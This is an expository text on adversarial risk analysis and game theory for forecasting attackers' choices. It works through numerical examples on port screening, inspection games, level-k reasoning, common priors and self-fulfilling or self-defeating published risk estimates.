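Screening in secret would never be worth its cost to the port, because it costs 60 units and prevents at most 50 units of damage. All of the net benefit of screening comes from deterrence. Other defences do work in secret, but then the attacker has to guess what the defender has done, and the defender has to predict his guess.

One way to organize this reasoning is *level-k thinking*, which the economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed in the 1990s. A level-0 agent doesn't consider the opponent's reasoning. A level-1 agent makes the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 agent makes the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on. Suppose one patrol can guard either the quay, where an attack would do 100 units of damage, or the ferry terminal, where an attack would do 90. The patrol stops any attack on the site it guards. A level-0 attacker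 goes for the more valuable site, the quay, so a level-1 defender guards the quay. A level-2 attacker expects this and goes for the terminal, so a level-3 defender guards the terminal.

Banks and colleagues report that people rarely reason beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. The director can assign a probability to each level instead of deciding which one the attacker is on. If $w$ is her resulting probability that he will attack the quay, guarding the quay gives an expected loss of $90(1-w)$ and guarding the terminal gives $100w$. She should guard the quay if $w$ is above about 0.47.

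The chain of guesses could go on forever, but Rios and colleagues continue it only as long as the defender knows something about the next level. When she has no more information, she gives a probability directly or uses a *non-informative* distribution, such as one that treats every value as equally likely. They require a sensitivity test to check whether the advice depends on how she ended the chain.

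They work through an example in which the US government decides whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, and hijackers can't find out what it decides. The government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the threat comes from a sophisticated kind of attacker, who can think through the government's decision. It doesn't know what probability of a hijacking this attacker thinks it has in mind, so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. From this it simulates what he would expect the government to do, and then what he would do himself. He attempts a hijacking in 84 percent of the simulations. The government knows less about how the other kind of attacker reasons, so it directly assumes that he thinks there is about a 75 percent chance of marshals on board. He attempts a hijacking in 39 percent of the simulations. The overall probability of an attempted hijacking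 is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75. At this probability, the government's expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

With the utilities in this example, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 0.31. The arbitrary step at the end of the chain can't lower it that far. Even if the sophisticated attacker were certain that marshals were on board, he would still attempt a hijacking with a probability of about 0.60, and the overall probability would be about 0.56. The government can therefore be confident in choosing marshals without knowing what the attacker thinks it expects, provided that the other inputs are right.

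### Not knowing how the attacker decides

So far the attacker has maximized expected utility, but real attackers might follow orders, copy other groups or stick to a favourite method. Banks and colleagues, following Merrick and Parnell, divide the defender's uncertainty into three parts. In the screening example, *aleatory uncertainty* is about whether the scanners catch a particular shipment once both sides have chosen. *Epistemic uncertainty* is about $k$ and the attacker's beliefs about the scanners. *Concept uncertainty* is about how the attacker turns his aims and beliefs into a choice. Concept uncertainty is also a lack of knowledge, but it is worth naming separately because an analyst can choose the range of $k$ carefully and still be wrong about what the attacker does with it.

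The simplest way to handle uncertainty about how the attacker thinks is to use a mixture. An analyst gives a probability to each account of his thinking, predicts his choice under each one, and averages the predictions using those probabilities as weights. The rows of the screening table can serve as three such accounts. Suppose the director gives probability 0.2 to an attacker who attacks the port whatever happens, 0.5 to one whose only alternative is to give up, and 0.3 to one who can also switch sites. Her expected loss with screening is then 0.2 × 90 + 0.5 × 66.4 + 0.3 × 85, or about 77, so she should screen. If she swaps the last two probabilities, the expected loss rises to just over 80, and she should not screen.

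Other analysts assume that the attacker tends towards better options without always taking the best one. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) covers two such rules, one of which makes the probability of each option proportional to its utility. In 2002, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema used a version of this rule to forecast terrorist threats. Rios and colleagues objected that an attacker who maximizes expected utility would certainly choose his best option. That is true of such an attacker, but the objection doesn't apply if the analyst thinks that real attackers make mistakes.

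The other rule, the *multinomial logit*, makes the probability of each option proportional to $e^u$, where $u$ is its utility. When the attacker can only attack the port or give up, and $k$ is again spread evenly from 0 to 2, this rule gives a probability of attack of about 0.40 with screening and 0.65 without. The expected losses are about 72 with screening and 52 without, so the director shouldn't screen. When the attacker had the same aims but maximized expected utility, the advice was to screen.

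The logit result also depends on the units of utility, which are arbitrary. If the analyst multiplies all the attacker's utilities by ten, the probabilities of attack become about 0.22 with screening and over 0.99 without, and screening is the better choice again. An analyst using this rule therefore needs evidence of both what the attacker wants and how strongly he responds to differences between his options. *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016) proposes another approach, in which the defender maximizes her expected utility but the attacker need not maximize his.

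### Learning from the attacker's past choices

If an attacker has made similar choices before, the analyst can use the record. She first gives each option $i$ a number $\alpha_i$, which works like a count of imaginary past choices and expresses what she believed before seeing the record. If he has really chosen option $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, her probability that he chooses it next is

$$\pi_D(a_i) = \frac{\alpha_i + x_i}{\sum_j (\alpha_j + x_j)}.$$

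Statisticians call this a *Dirichlet* update, after the distribution it uses. It extends the rule for failing pumps, $(k+1)/(n+2)$, to more than two outcomes. Suppose smugglers can use trucks, boats or containers, and used trucks for four of their last seven runs and boats for the other three. An analyst who starts with $\alpha_i = 1$ for each option gets probabilities for the next run of 0.5 for trucks, 0.4 for boats and 0.1 for containers.

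Banks and colleagues suggest this formula for an attacker who doesn't reason about the defender. It treats his choices as exchangeable and doesn't account for new defences. If the authorities start searching every truck, the formula will still give trucks a probability of 0.5.

An analyst can also use past choices to learn how the opponent thinks. Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Traversal*, apply this to a convoy crossing a city during an insurgency. The convoy's commander gains something at every new intersection and loses something on every road she takes, but she doesn't know the amounts in advance. At each turn, the insurgent leader can send reinforcements to one neighbouring intersection, which cuts her gain there by 30 percent. A level-0 leader reinforces the intersection most valuable to the commander. A level-1 leader expects her to avoid that intersection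 and usually reinforces the second most valuable.

The commander starts out thinking that both types are equally likely. Suppose she drives to an intersection that she thought had a 70 percent chance of being the best and a 20 percent chance of being the second best. These are also her probabilities that he sent reinforcements there if he is level-0 and if he is level-1, respectively. Her gain is disappointing, a result four times as likely if he sent reinforcements as if he didn't. The relative likelihood of this result is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 if he is level-0 and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 if he is level-1. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that he is level-0 is 3.1/4.7, or 0.66. Banks and colleagues use a slower rule, which counts the result as only a fraction of one observation and raises the probability to just 0.55. Their rule suits a leader whose type may change from one turn to the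 next. In their simulations his type never changes, so the commander could have learned faster.

The simulations used 100 randomly generated networks of 36 intersections. The commander's average reward was about 70 without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Allowing for an opponent raised her reward by about five points when there was one and lowered it by nearly five when there wasn't. On these figures, she should allow for an opponent if she thinks it more likely than not that there is one. But the simulated opponent was always one of the two types she considered, and she knew how much harm he could do. The gain therefore comes from a roughly correct model of her opponent, and the simulations don't show how much she would lose with a wrong one.

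### Asking for the parts or for the whole

The director could instead ask an expert directly how likely an attack is. Merrick and Parnell examined this choice when they compared methods for container screening in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011). They concluded that judging an attacker's possible decisions is complex, especially because he adapts to what the defender does. In their view, ARA and related methods help to break this judgement into parts, and show openly how the attacker adapts and where the risk moves. Because they used illustrative examples, their comparison covers what the methods require and reveal but doesn't test which makes better forecasts.

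In the screening example, an engineer can estimate the success rate and an intelligence analyst can judge how much the attacker minds failing.

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues make the second question easier by giving failure a utility of 0 and success a utility of 1. The utility of not attacking, $u$, is then the probability of success at which the attacker wouldn't care whether he attacked. So the analyst can ask how likely success would have to be for the attacker to go ahead. In the screening example, this threshold is $k/(1+k)$, so an attacker with $k = 1$ needs at least an even chance of success. In their illustration, the defender expects the threshold to be fairly low, and thinks the attacker puts his chance of success between 0.5 and 1 without a defence and between 0.1 and 0.4 with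 one. The resulting probability of attack is 0.92 without the defence and 0.43 with it.

They also claim that their method gives more precise probabilities than direct questions, but their comparison doesn't support this. For direct questions, they measured how widely an expert's probability might vary if they knew almost nothing about it. For ARA, they measured how much the result of a simulation with 10,000 draws varied from one run to the next. The second figure is tiny because there are so many draws, and a million draws would make it a hundred times smaller without revealing anything more about the attacker.

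Gomez and colleagues tested the approach on people. In April 2019, they asked 96 participants how likely it was that Theresa May would call an election in the next 30 days, that the head of Coca-Cola would announce a cannabis drink, and that Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition. The participants then estimated each person's chance of success and the lowest chance at which that person would act. Somebody who thinks the chance of success is above that threshold should normally think the person is more likely than not to act. About 30 percent of the 288 original forecasts were on the wrong side of one half by this test, and nearly 64 percent of participants failed it at least once. When the researchers repeated the first question at the end, only about 30 percent of participants changed their answers.

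This is good evidence that people don't do the calculation in their heads when they answer directly. Only the accuracy of the forecasts can show which answer was better, because the participants may have judged the whole well and the parts badly.

### The burden of inputs

ARA replaces one hard question with many others. Banks and colleagues, in their 2020 overview, list what the defender has to supply for each kind of attacker, in addition to her own utilities and her own probabilities for the outcomes. For attackers who can't see the defence, the list looks like this:

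| Kind of attacker | What the defender has to supply about him |
|---|---|
| Level-0 | Probabilities for his actions, from records or experts |
| Level-1 | His utilities, his probabilities for the outcomes, and his beliefs about what she will do |
| Level-2 | His utilities and his probabilities for the outcomes, plus what he thinks about her utilities, her probabilities for the outcomes and her forecast of his choice |

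Except for the level-0 attacker, each item is a distribution rather than a single number, and the defender may need a separate one for every combination of choices. With ten defences and ten attacks, the attacker's probabilities of success alone could require a hundred distributions. The items may also depend on each other. Ríos Insua and colleagues warn that costlier attacks will often bring the attacker larger benefits, so an analyst who draws costs and benefits independently will simulate some implausible attackers. They also describe a method by Wang and Bier that reduces the work. Experts only rank the attacker's options, and a computer finds distributions of his priorities that fit the rankings.

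A sceptic could say that this derivation only moves the uncertainty from the attack to $k$. The director didn't know the probability of attack, so she made up a distribution for $k$, and she knows no more about $k$ than she did about the attack.

This objection is strongest when she knows nothing about $k$, because she can express that ignorance in more than one way, and each gives a different probability. She spread her belief evenly over $k$ from 0 to 2, which gave a probability of attack of 0.21 when the only alternative was to give up. She could equally well have spread it evenly over the attacker's threshold $k/(1+k)$, which then runs from 0 to 2/3. An attacker with a 0.3 chance of success would go ahead if his threshold were below 0.3, and the probability of that is 0.45, about twice the first figure.

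The first of two good replies is that the director may not need a precise probability to choose a defence. If the attacker can only attack the port or give up, screening is the better choice as long as the probability of attack with screening is below two thirds, and both 0.21 and 0.45 are well below that.

The second is that there may be more evidence about the parts than about the whole. Suppose intelligence reports show that the attacker once turned down a different target, although he thought he had an even chance of success there. If nothing else put him off, his $k$ must be above 1. He would then attack neither the port nor the second site if the port screens, so the expected loss with screening would be 60, and the director should screen. She could not have learned this from a count of past attacks on ports.

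These replies don't always work. Suppose there is a second site, the director has no such report, and she thinks $k$ could be as high as 3. Screening is now worth its cost only if the probability of an attack on the second site is below 0.4. If she spreads her belief evenly over $k$, the probability is one third and she should screen. If she spreads it evenly over the threshold, the probability is two thirds and she shouldn't. Her information doesn't favour either method. Rios and colleagues would say here that the analysis isn't finished, and that she should collect more intelligence on how much the attacker minds failing before she relies on the result.

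## Why not take the probability from game theory?

The director had to guess how much the attacker minds failing, and in the hardest case the advice depended on how she expressed her ignorance. Game theorists can avoid this guess by assuming that each side knows what the other wants and reasons well. They then look for choices where each side is responding as well as it can to the other. In some conflicts this gives a definite probability for what the other side will do.

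### The inspection game

Suppose a shipping company can save money by declaring dangerous cargo harmless. It gains 1 if it cheats and nobody inspects, and loses 2 if an inspector catches it. An inspection costs the port 2, and a false declaration that nobody catches costs the port 10. Each side chooses without seeing what the other has done.

| | The port inspects | The port doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
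| The company cheats | company −2, port −2 | company 1, port −10 |
| The company is honest | company 0, port −2 | company 0, port 0 |

No pair of definite choices is stable. If the port always inspects, the company will be honest and the inspections will waste money. If the port then stops inspecting, the company will cheat.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The only equilibrium here is in mixed strategies, where each side chooses among its options with fixed probabilities. If the port inspects with probability $q$, cheating is worth $(1-q) - 2q$ to the company, or $1 - 3q$, which is zero when $q$ is 1/3. If the company cheats with probability $p$, the port loses 2 by inspecting and $10p$ by not inspecting, which are equal when $p$ is 0.2. These two probabilities form the equilibrium.

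A game theorist could therefore tell the director that the probability of cheating is 0.2 without looking at any record of past cheating. This number is the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of missing a false declaration, so, strangely, it depends only on the port's payoffs. If the penalty for cheating rises from 2 to 4, the company is indifferent when $1 - 5q = 0$, so the probability of inspection falls to 1/5, while the probability of cheating stays at 0.2. The port's expected loss also stays at 2, because what it saves on inspections equals what it loses to additional undetected cheating. Reducing the cost of an inspection from 2 to 1, however, lowers the probability of cheating to 0.1.

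### Is it a fallacy to treat an opponent like the weather?

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, used a game like this between drivers and the police to describe the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, his name for treating a rational opponent as part of nature. Someone without an umbrella can take the probability of rain as given, because rain doesn't depend on who goes out. But the police have a reason to patrol more when drivers speed and less when they don't. In equilibrium, heavier fines therefore reduce policing but not speeding. Economists who overlooked the police's incentives had concluded that heavier fines would reduce speeding. Tsebelis found the same mistake in work on regulation, economic sanctions and the supervision of subordinates.

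Tsebelis argued that the result doesn't require drivers and police to reason perfectly, because the equilibrium is the same if they switch to whatever has been working better for them. He also cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, since the review didn't show that penalties have no effect. As Tsebelis noted, governments may impose heavier penalties when crime rises, which could hide a deterrent effect in the data.

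The claim about penalties depends on how the game is set up. Suppose each further inspection costs more than the last because the port has to pay for overtime. When the port inspects a share $q$ of containers, one more inspection costs $6q$, so it should inspect until $6q = 10p$. With a penalty of 2, the port still inspects 1/3 of containers and cheating is still at 0.2. With a penalty of 4, the port inspects only 1/5 of containers and cheating falls to 0.12, so the heavier penalty does reduce cheating.

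The port might also be able to commit to an inspection rate. If it publishes a rate slightly above 1/3 and keeps to it, the company has no reason to cheat, and the port loses about 0.67 instead of 2. Raising the penalty to 4 lets the port publish a rate just above 1/5 and cuts its loss to about 0.4. Tsebelis assumed that the police would relax once drivers obeyed the law, which is true only if the police can't commit to a level of enforcement.

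His broader point is that an analyst shouldn't hold the opponent's probability fixed while changing the policy. ARA already follows this advice by using a separate probability of attack for each defence that the attacker can see. Still, it can be reasonable to treat other people's choices like the weather. Tsebelis raises the objection in a note that no individual driver affects what the police do. One driver deciding whether to speed today may therefore be able to treat the probability of a patrol as fixed.

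### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Suppose the director accepts 0.2 as her probability that the company will cheat. She then loses 2 on average whether she inspects or not, so the number doesn't help her decide. She should inspect if she thinks cheating is more likely than that, and not if she thinks it is less likely. The equilibrium probability is her break-even point, and she still doesn't know whether the company's probability of cheating is above or below it. Similarly, for the patrol that could guard either the quay or the ferry terminal, the equilibrium probability of an attack on the quay is about 0.47, which is also the patrol's break-even point.

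In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) proposed a simpler approach. A player needs only her own probabilities for what the others will do, and should choose whatever maximizes her expected utility. If the company's record and reputation lead the director to put the probability of cheating at 0.05, she shouldn't inspect. They pointed out that some standard distinctions in game theory then matter much less, such as whether there are more than two players and whether one side's gain is the other's loss, because in every case a player has one probability distribution over what everybody else will do. Whether the game is repeated matters more, because earlier rounds give her evidence.

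Players can be rational and use all their information without reaching a Nash equilibrium or any other standard solution, a point Levi credits to Kadane and Larkey in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*.

In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi (1982) replied that they were throwing away important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He thought game theory could help people form reasonable expectations even when they didn't expect complete rationality.

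The director would sometimes be foolish to ignore this information. If the port starts scanning every container and the company knows it, cheating is certain to lose the company 2. She should then give cheating a very low probability, even if the company often cheated before the scanners arrived. Kadane and Larkey's approach allows this, because the company's good sense is part of her evidence. The disagreement is about how much she can infer from that good sense.

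Others joined in the following year. Roth (1983), in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, reconsidered the dispute in light of some empirical results. Rothkopf (1983), in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, focused on bidding and proposed models of competitors who are guided only partly by a rational analysis of the competition. *On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* called the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but said managers should pay attention to the differences.

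In *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), Kadane and Larkey complained that researchers often confuse how people should decide with how they do decide. An equilibrium could be sensible advice for two firms that hire the same consultant but a bad forecast of what a smuggler will do.

### How much follows from rationality?

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out what players can conclude from rationality alone. They assumed that rationality is *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is stronger than *mutual knowledge*, which requires only the first of these. If the director emails each shipping company separately about a new fine, they all know about it, but none can be sure that the others do. If she announces it at a meeting that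 they all attend, it becomes common knowledge.

A strategy is *rationalizable* if it is a best reply to some belief about what the others will do, where that belief gives weight only to strategies that are themselves best replies to some such belief, and so on. Suppose an attack on the quay or the terminal does at least 10 units of damage even when the patrol is there, while an attack on an old warehouse does at most 5. A group that wants to do damage will never attack the warehouse. The director can work this out, so she won't guard the warehouse, and the group can count on that.

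ARA can include the same reasoning. Suppose the defender thinks that, whatever defence she chooses, the most the attacker could gain from one attack is less than the least he could gain from another. Banks and colleagues show that she should then give the first attack probability zero.

In the inspection game, however, this reasoning does not rule out any choice. The company might cheat because it expects no inspection. It might expect no inspection because it thinks the director trusts it to be honest, and she might trust it because she thinks it fears an inspection. No step in this chain is irrational, and a similar chain supports each of the other choices. Common knowledge of rationality is therefore compatible with any probability of cheating from 0 to 1. Harsanyi was right that rationality is information, but deriving 0.2 from it requires a further assumption.

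### Mixed strategies as beliefs

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what that further assumption could be. They treated a player's mixed strategy as other people's beliefs about what the player will do, a reading that had become popular among game theorists since the 1970s. On this reading, the company makes a definite choice, 0.2 is the director's degree of belief that it will cheat, and 1/3 is the company's degree of belief that she will inspect.

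On Aumann and Brandenburger's reading, the 20 percent is a subjective probability that describes the director's uncertainty, so the company needs no reason to cheat exactly 20 percent of the time. On the older reading, the company deliberately randomizes. This is puzzling because the company does equally well by cheating or being honest when the port inspects with probability 1/3, so it has no particular reason to cheat at exactly that rate. If it did randomize, for example by rolling a fair five-sided die, 0.2 would be an objective chance, like the probabilities a port uses to randomize its patrols.

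Tsebelis insisted that mixed strategies are a completely different concept from ordinary probabilities, which measure a lack of information. If mixed strategies are beliefs, this contrast is much weaker. The director's 0.2 is then an ordinary degree of belief about something she doesn't know, although the company may be trying to hide it from her.

Aumann and Brandenburger proved that two players' beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if each knows the payoffs, that the other is rational, and what the other believes. Suppose the director in the inspection game thinks the company will cheat with probability 0.1.

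1. At 0.1 she would rather not inspect.
2. The company knows her belief and knows she is rational, so it is certain that she won't inspect.
3. She knows that the company is certain of this, and that it is rational, so she should be certain that it will cheat.

This contradicts her probability of 0.1. Every other pair of beliefs fails in a similar way, except 0.2 for cheating and 1/3 for inspection.

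The theorem requires only mutual knowledge, which surprised many people who had assumed that equilibrium depended on common knowledge. But even this is demanding, because the director has to know what probability the company gives to an inspection, and the company has to know her probability that it will cheat. An armed group in hiding, for example, is unlikely to tell her what it expects the port to do. And if she already knew the company's belief and payoffs, she could usually predict its choice without an equilibrium.

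These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Aumann and Brandenburger remark that players can also "blunder into" an equilibrium. With three or more players, two of them may hold different beliefs about the third, so the theorem also requires that the players' beliefs be common knowledge and that the players have a common prior, described below. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) cites several later papers that get the same results from somewhat weaker assumptions about common knowledge.

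None of this explains how the players come to have matching beliefs. In *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, Ismail (2022) asked whether players could reach them by reasoning, if they know that everyone is rational and that everyone's beliefs will turn out to be correct. He proved that these two assumptions can contradict each other, although they are consistent in two-player games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Many security problems aren't games of that kind. In the inspection game, for example, both sides would be better off with no cheating and no inspections than with an inspector catching the company.

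### Does a common prior make a probability objective?

Players have a *common prior* if their probabilities differ only because they have different information, as though they had started with the same probabilities and then learned different things.

Robert Aumann made this assumption in a well-known theorem of 1987. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) explains the theorem as showing that rational players with a common prior will play a *correlated equilibrium*, in which their choices can depend on signals that are related to each other. In the paper's example, Ann and Bob can each yield or stand firm. If both yield, they get 4 each. If only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both stand firm, they get nothing.

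A referee could pick at random from three outcomes: both yield, only Ann yields, or only Bob yields. The referee privately tells each player what to do. If Ann hears "yield", she thinks Bob is equally likely to yield or stand firm, so she expects 2.5 whether she obeys or not. If she hears "stand firm", she knows that Bob will yield, so she gets 5 by obeying and 4 by disobeying. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so neither player gains by disobeying.

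The probability that Bob yields is 2/3 here. But the game also has three Nash equilibria, in which he yields with probability 0, 1/2 or 1. An analyst who takes the probability from game theory therefore has to choose between at least four answers, and she can't tell from the payoffs which is right. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) restates the conditions under which Aumann's approach gives a Nash equilibrium. The players' choices have to be independent under the common prior, and the referee's instructions aren't independent.

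A common prior explains why people with the same information agree on a probability, but it doesn't make that probability objective, in the sense of a frequency or a physical chance, because people can share a mistake. Suppose the director and the attacker both start out thinking that a certain type of fuse fails 10 percent of the time, when it has failed in 40 percent of a long series of tests. Their common prior about the fuse would then be badly wrong.

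Rational people also needn't have a common prior. The two analysts who read the same file and put the probability of an attack at 0.001 and 0.6 were both coherent. In 1983 Harsanyi discussed several rules that might narrow the choice of prior, including the principle of indifference, maximum entropy (choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts) and a preference for simpler hypotheses. If such rules allowed only one prior, all rational people would share it. Their probabilities would then be "objective" in Jaynes's sense, but they would not be frequencies or chances.

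Aumann proved in 1976 that if people have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. So if two analysts tell each other their probabilities, discuss them, and still openly disagree, they either had different priors or haven't drawn the right conclusions from each other's opinions. Risk analysts often disagree like this, which is a good reason not to assume a common prior even among colleagues, let alone between a port and the people planning to attack it.

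A deeper problem, according to Hédoin, is that Aumann's prior covers everything in the game, including each player's own choices, whereas Savage's theory gave a decision maker probabilities only for things outside her control. A common prior therefore requires the director to have a probability for her own inspection, which Spohn and Levi say she can't have while she is deciding. Hédoin concludes that it is hard to say what the common prior means. In *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* (1982), Spohn had already objected that even Harsanyi's Bayesian version of game theory was closer in spirit to game theory than to decision theory.

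### When the attacker sees the defence

Harsanyi's Bayesian version, from 1967, doesn't require the players to know each other's payoffs. Each player has a *type*, hidden from the others, which determines what that player wants and believes about outcomes. But the players have a common prior over the types. In a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*, each type of each player plays a best reply to the other players' strategies.

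Banks and colleagues show that this gives the same advice as ARA when the attacker sees the defence before choosing. Let $\tau$ be the attacker's type, $\pi(\tau)$ its prior probability, and $a^*(d,\tau)$ the attack that this type chooses after seeing defence $d$. Let $\psi_D(d,a)$ be the defender's expected utility once both sides have chosen. Then

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,\psi_D\big(d, a^*(d,\tau)\big) = \sum_a \psi_D(d,a)\,p_D(a \mid d).$$

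A game theorist computes the left side by averaging over types. An ARA analyst adds the same terms in a different order, first summing the probabilities of all the types that would choose each attack, which gives $p_D(a \mid d)$, and then averaging over attacks.

In the container-screening example, the attacker's type is $k$. A game theorist who assumes a uniform prior on $k$ from 0 to 2 gets the same probabilities of attack as the director did. The attacker need not share this prior, because he can see whether the port screens. The argument over common priors therefore does not affect the advice when attackers observe the defence before acting.

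If the analyst assumes that she knows the attacker's type, a small change in the type she assumes can reverse her advice. If $k$ is 0.40, he attacks even if the port screens, so screening leads to a loss of 90 and the director should not screen. If $k$ is 0.45, screening deters him and the loss is 60, so the director should screen.

Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*, found the same weakness in a larger example. A company worth 7 million euros chooses a computer security level from 0 to 9, and a hacker sees the level before deciding whether to attack. When the company knows exactly how much the hacker likes risk and how likely he thinks he is to succeed, the equilibrium choice is level 8.

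They then varied these assumptions 10,000 times. Level 8 remained the best choice in only 25 percent of cases, while level 9 was best in 42 percent and level 7 in 16 percent. In the worst case, level 8 gave the company 42.5 percent less expected utility than the best choice. This is because level 8 only just deters the hacker. By their figures, he would attack at level 8 if his taste for risk were about 15 percent stronger than assumed, but level 9 would deter him even if that taste were twice as strong as assumed.

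When Ekin and colleagues gave the defender a distribution over the hacker's tastes and beliefs, the ARA choice was level 9, and it stayed there when they made her much less certain about his beliefs. This is a good argument for admitting uncertainty about an attacker, but not for choosing ARA over game theory as a whole, because the attacker moves second and a Bayes-Nash analysis with the same distribution would also choose level 9. They also tested the ARA and game-theory choices differently. Level 9 was the best choice in less than half of the 10,000 variations, and its advantage is that it avoids the worst mistakes.

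### When neither side sees the other's choice

The methods can disagree when both sides choose at the same time, because the attacker's choice depends on what he expects the defender to do. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires his expectation to match her actual strategy, whereas ARA lets her assign his expectation any distribution that reflects her evidence about him.

In the inspection game, let $q$ be the probability the company assigns to an inspection. Suppose the director has no idea what $q$ is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The company cheats if $q$ is below 1/3, so her probability that it cheats is 1/3. She should always inspect, because she loses 2 by inspecting and would lose 3.3 on average by not inspecting. In equilibrium she would inspect only a third of the time.

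The calculation assumes that the company may not know how she reasons. If the company does know, a game theorist could reasonably object that, if her reasoning is right, a clever company will expect an inspection and won't cheat.

The objection is stronger when the game is repeated. If the penalty rises to 5, the company cheats only when it thinks the probability of an inspection is below 1/6. The director's probability that the company will cheat falls to about 0.17, which is below her break-even point, so she stops inspecting. This works only until the company notices that inspections have stopped and starts to cheat every time. An ARA analyst has to keep updating her distribution for what the company expects, or she will commit Tsebelis's fallacy.

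Players can also reach equilibrium without a shared prior by playing repeatedly. Banks and colleagues mention *fictitious play*, in which each player makes the best reply to how often the other has chosen each option. Under suitable conditions, the players' strategies approach a Nash equilibrium as they play more rounds. The equilibrium probability is therefore more believable for a company that sends thousands of containers through the port every year than for a group planning a single attack.

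Supporters of ARA also argue that it needs fewer inputs. For a simultaneous game with $n$ players, *Insider threat modeling* (2019) counts $n-1$ probability distributions in ARA, one for each opponent, compared with $n(n-1)$ in Bayesian game theory. With three players, that is two instead of six. But the count for ARA includes only the final distributions for the opponents' choices. If the director derives them by modelling how each opponent thinks about the others, she needs many more.

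The director can give equilibrium reasoning partial weight by including it as one account in a mixture, as Banks and colleagues suggest. Suppose she thinks the company is equally likely to play the equilibrium or to behave as similar companies have in the past. If similar companies cheated 5 percent of the time, her probability of cheating is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.125, and she shouldn't inspect. If they cheated 40 percent of the time, it is 0.3, and she should. The equilibrium probability of 0.2 is exactly her break-even point, so unless she is certain of the equilibrium account, her decision depends on whether the alternative puts the probability of cheating above or below 0.2.

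## What if the agent sees the estimate, or knows more than the estimator?

In their 2010 paper, Ezell, von Winterfeldt and colleagues repeated the view that the probability of an attack, like that of a natural hazard, depends on the analyst's present knowledge. They saw "no fundamental difference in this type of conditioning" between the two.

Brown and Cox thought this was wrong and could mislead a government into spending its money badly. Unlike an earthquake, an armed group may see the analyst's estimate and react to it, and it may know things about its own plans that she doesn't. Keeping the estimate secret would solve the first problem but not the second.

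### Rankings that defeat or fulfil themselves

Suppose the port's analysts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the group gets hold of the ranking. In Brown and Cox's first example, the group avoids the top two because the port may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they are probably too difficult. It therefore always carries out the third, whatever order the analysts choose, and the attacks they rank as most likely never happen.

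The analysts may still know exactly what is coming. If they have published a ranking and know the group's rule, they can privately predict the third attack on the list. They just can't publish a ranking that will be right. (They could publish a statement that all five attacks are equally likely. That has no middle, and if the group then picks at random, the statement is true.)

In the second example, the group has little idea which attacks would work, so it attempts whichever one the analysts rank as most likely to succeed. Brown and Cox point out that the analysts could then rank the attacks with a random number generator and predict the target just as well. They are right about the target, but a random ranking could still be wrong about which attack would succeed, and the port would still need good engineering to know how much damage to expect.

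The port could also easily manipulate a group like this by putting at the top of the list an attack that it is well prepared to stop. Brown and Cox make the milder suggestion that a defender may be able to reduce a threat by revealing credible information about its research and countermeasures.

### Finding a forecast that stays true after publication

Economists debated this problem long before anyone applied it to terrorism. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in the same year, replied that a public forecast can change events and still come true.

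Let $R(p)$ be the probability of an attack if the port publishes the figure $p$. For an earthquake, $R$ is the same whatever the port publishes. Suppose that for the armed group it is

$$R(p) = 0.9 - 0.6p,$$

because a higher published figure makes the group expect more guards. If the analysts publish 0.9, the probability of an attack falls to 0.36. If they correct their figure to 0.36, the group relaxes and the probability rises to 0.684. The only figure that is still right after they publish it is the solution of $p = 0.9 - 0.6p$, which is 0.5625.

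Such a figure always exists if $R$ is continuous (has no jumps). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* that a drawing is enough to prove this for a single number. The drawing is a square with the published figure along the bottom, the resulting probability up the side, and a diagonal on which the two are equal. The curve for $R$ starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Since the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

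However, the figure may be of no practical use. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who halves the port's published estimate of his chance of success and waits until his actual chance reaches that level. If his chance rises gradually from zero as the guards get tired, a published estimate of 0.6 leads to an attack with a 0.3 chance of success, and an estimate of 0.3 leads to one with a 0.15 chance. Any positive estimate is therefore twice the actual chance, and only an estimate of zero would be correct.

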